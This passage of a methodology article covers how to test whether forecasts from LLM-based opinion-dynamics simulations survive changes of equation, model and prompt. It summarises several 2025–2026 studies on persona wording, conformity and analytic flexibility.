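Researchers also can't calibrate a simulation of 2040 with data from people living in 2040. If twins overstate the shift by 5 points today, they might overstate it by 1 point or understate it by 3 for people who grew up with AI advisers. Reweighting can correct for too many students in a sample, but it can't add people who grew up with AI advisers, because they don't exist yet. Forecasts about whole societies are harder still because the method needs many independent observations. Researchers can recruit several hundred groups of four, but when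 they forecast whether a whole population will lock in, each population counts as one observation.

### Which conclusions survive

Without data on the future, a researcher can still find out how much a forecast depends on arbitrary choices. Suppose the forecast is that a neutral AI adviser will make people's opinions more alike over 50 rounds. The researcher would fix who consults the adviser, how often, and how the adviser learns from them, and then vary three things:

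- the equation, using DeGroot, Friedkin–Johnsen and bounded confidence with a range of weights and thresholds;
- the language model that plays the people, with a different one as the adviser;
- the prompt, for instance by writing the persona as a list or as prose, negating the question, or leaving out the reminder of the initial opinion.

Each version also needs a matching run without the adviser. Testing four language models with five prompts each, with and without the adviser, takes 400 runs if each combination is run ten times. Larooij and Törnberg calculated a cost of $5 per run for a small model, so at that rate the 400 runs would cost about $2,000.

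The example of the four people at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 shows why the test needs both equations and language models. Bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.2 is enough to refute the claim that the AI brings them closer together. The claim that their average stays at 0.5 holds under all three equations but fails when a language model whose own position is 0.8 plays the people.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for reporting such tests. The form separates changes that represent a real difference, such as a more segregated network, from changes that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a persona description. If a result depends on the first kind of change, the researcher should limit the claim to those conditions. If it depends on the second kind, the result comes at least partly from the implementation.

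A persona's layout can strongly affect how agents behave. Ye and colleagues had two GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. Rewriting the same persona in a more descriptive style cut cooperation from 98% to 23%. Against simple programmed opponents, the same rewrite changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction between agents also magnified the effect in two of the other three models, but reduced it in the third. Ye and colleagues also ran a social media simulation, but they kept the agents' opinions fixed, so it tested whom agents reply to, not how they change their minds.

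Other studies have covered parts of the test for opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) used five prompt wordings on three models. The table lists its results beside those of three studies that varied the model.

| Study | What varied | What survived | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* | Four models, several levels of stubbornness | Stubborn camps kept disagreeing | The point of consensus without stubborn agents: 0.50, 0.44, 0.15 or 0.01, when the initial average was 0.50 |
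| Grisold and Schneider | Three models | Which kinds of AI adviser had most influence on average (correlations between models of 0.65 to 0.96) | The adviser's influence on a particular statement (0.30 to 0.38) |
| *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* | Two small models, with and without information about neighbours' opinions | Fully segregated camps did not reach agreement | Whether opinions moved at all in mixed networks |
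| *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* | Five prompts, three models | Agents followed the majority | Whether a group could get stuck on either of two opinions |

Broad patterns held up better than end points and thresholds. Unfortunately, the most important forecasts about value change are of end points, such as which values people will end up with, and thresholds, such as how much reliance on AI leads to lock-in. None of the four studies varied the equation, the language model and the prompt together in a human–AI loop. Grisold and Schneider came closest because they simulated people consulting an AI, but they didn't run their loop with an equation.

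Researchers also need to choose the versions before they see the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 survey participants in 252 defensible ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and the grouping of questions. Versions that did well on one measure of realism often did badly on another. Across 66 versions in a re-examination of a published study, the correlation between simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Researchers who pick a version to report after seeing the results could therefore make the same method look excellent or poor. Simulating more people does not solve this, since *Bias Cascade* found that success in reproducing human effects depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the number of simulated participants.

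A sensitivity test exposes hidden assumptions, but it doesn't correct wrong starting opinions or excess conformity. If every version starts from the same mistaken opinions, they can all produce the same wrong forecast. Including equations gives some protection against faults that language models share, because equations don't pick up opinions about the question from training text.
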